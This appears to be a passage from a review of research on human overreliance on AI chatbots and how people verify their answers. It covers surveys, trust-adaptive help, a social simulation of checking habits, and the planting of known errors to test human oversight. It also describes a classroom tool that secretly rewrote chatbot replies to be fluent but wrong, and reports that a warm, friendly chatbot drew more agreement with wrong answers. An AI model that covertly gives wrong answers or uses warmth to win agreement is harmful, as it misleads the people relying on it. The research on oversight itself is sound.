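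Surveys over longer periods have found people using AI more while becoming less sure of themselves. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), daily use rose from 76.2% to 95.7% over three waves, while confidence in verifying AI answers to complex problems fell from 65.0% to 59.1%. Some of these people may have become more realistic rather than less able. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year. Their self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87, while their positive and negative attitudes to it both weakened. A survey of attitudes could therefore miss growing reliance.

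### Who decides to verify

In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six factual questions using a chatbot that was wrong on three of them, while a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Whether they checked the chatbot's answers depended mainly on attitudes they already held, such as their trust in chatbots, and less on the answer itself. Some always checked, partly because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot, and others never did.

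People who knew more about chatbots were more often right when the chatbot was wrong. This suggests that lessons might help, although these people may have differed in other ways too. Those who consulted another AI source also tended to be more accurate, but those who searched the web did not. A second AI system may be a quick check, but like the coloured cues for physicians, it could share the first one's mistakes. People also agreed more often with wrong answers from a chatbot that the researchers had made warm and friendly than from a neutral one.

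*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) argues that checking may work as a routine separate from trust. If so, a lesson might do better to teach a habit, such as always opening the source of a figure that goes into a memo, than to try to keep people's trust low. Consistent with this, the spacecraft students kept checking the aid as their trust in it recovered. With a very reliable chatbot, though, the routine should cover only figures where an error would be unusually likely or serious.

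Reminders are a weak substitute for such a habit. Kelley and colleagues suggest that showing regular users the same notice at every prompt may be unhelpful, although new users may need reminding more often.

### What colleagues appear to do

People also learn from one another whether checking is normal. Ahana Biswas (2026) explored this in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, using a computer simulation of 400 users. At each of 100 steps, a simulated user solves a task alone, accepts the AI's answer, or verifies it. Users who verify the answer learn how good it was, while those who accept it get a vaguer and more favorable impression.

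The simulated users can also see what others in their network do, and each one who accepts answers unchecked makes this more attractive to the rest. With hard tasks and a poor AI, users verified 29% of the time when this social pull was absent and almost never when it was strong. Biswas then tried three remedies with a moderate pull:

| Change | Users who verify | Average loss compared with the best choice |
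|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.22 |
| Verification made visible to others | 100% | 0.07 |
| Social pull weakened | 17% | 0.20 |
| Verification made cheaper | 12% | 0.24 |

Making verification visible had a much larger effect than making it less burdensome, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the simulation's settings. In the simulation's units, seeing everyone else verify added 1.0 to the appeal of verifying. Reducing the burden added at most 0.15, and removing it entirely would have added no more than 0.20. When visibility was given less weight, the recovery was only partial. In the paper's sensitivity analysis for poor AI and hard tasks, the burden of verifying influenced overreliance more than any other factor.

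The simulation doesn't use data on real users, so its results are hypotheses, not evidence of what works. The hypothesis is still worth testing. If the office worker's team noted beside each figure who had checked it and where, new colleagues would see that checking was normal. With a very reliable chatbot, the pressure to do as colleagues do could lead everyone to waste time checking everything.

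### Responding to a user's current trust

A lesson or a fixed schedule of reminders treats all users alike, even though some trust the assistant too much and others too little. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested help that changes with the user's trust. Laypeople answered 30 school science questions and doctors diagnosed 30 written cases, both with a simulated AI that was right 64% to 71% of the time. After each question or case, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

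Trust affected how people treated the next answer. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The researchers therefore had the AI explain its answer when trust was 4 or lower and give reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was 9 or 10.

Both changes helped, and they tended to help less when the AI gave such explanations every time. In another experiment, 60 laypeople answered the science questions with the language model Llama 3.1. The table covers only cases in which their first answer differed from the model's.

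| | Usual help | Help adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right answers when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong answers when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

When trust was low or high, people with the usual help accepted right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. With the adapted help, the gap was 31.8 points. This suggests that the adapted help made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and not just more or less willing to accept answers. Making people wait ten seconds when their trust was high also reduced overreliance, but showing a message that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low.

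These results depend on information that a chatbot rarely has. Participants reported their trust after every question, and when Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer it from the interactions alone, their best estimate correlated with the reported level at only about 0.5. Participants also received ground-truth feedback throughout. Without it, a user's trust may stay high after errors, and the system may not detect them.

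High trust was a reasonable warning sign here because the AI was about as accurate as participants working alone. If a chatbot were right 99% of the time, reasons to doubt its answers would mostly appear beside correct ones. A more efficient approach might be to time boosters by trust, showing people examples of errors again when they have begun to accept every answer. None of these experiments tested that.

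### Planting known errors

An organisation could create the missing feedback by planting errors and revealing them after the user has accepted or rejected the answer. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* proposes planting known errors in work that people have already verified and tracking how many of those errors staff detect over time. Because the rest of the work is known to be right, the organisation can also count false alarms, and so calculate d′ and spot blanket distrust.

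*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) discusses similar tests for the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Researchers would record whether staff monitoring a system for a set period noticed bad outputs and overrode them correctly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also treats the quality of human oversight as something to measure. Some professions already have other kinds of regular tests. For example, licensed operators of American nuclear reactors must pass an operating test every year.

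These are proposals, and none comes with a trial showing that periodic planted errors improve or maintain calibrated reliance. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the closest example in use, a classroom tool that let pupils configure their own chatbots. Whenever a configuration was unclear, incomplete or incoherent, the tool secretly rewrote the chatbot's reply to be fluent but wrong, and pupils could not turn this off. The planted errors stopped once the configuration improved, so the tool may have taught pupils that good instructions prevent errors, although even a well-instructed chatbot can make up a figure.

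The firm needs to limit how many errors it plants. If the office worker's chatbot is wrong 1% of the time and the firm plants one error in every 50 answers, the worker sees errors about 3% of the time, below the 5% at which checking every figure becomes worthwhile. With one planted error in every 20 answers, the rate would be about 6%, and the worker would have reason to check every figure just to catch errors that the firm was about to reveal anyway.

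Measuring one person's accuracy takes a long time if only one answer in 50 contains a planted error. If someone catches 70% of planted errors, the firm needs about 50 planted errors, and so 2,500 answers, to estimate that rate to within 13 percentage points. A team of 25 could reach that total with 100 answers each, but the result would be a rate for the team, not for any one member. It would also apply only to the kinds of error the firm had planted, so the firm would have to replace them as the chatbot's real errors changed.
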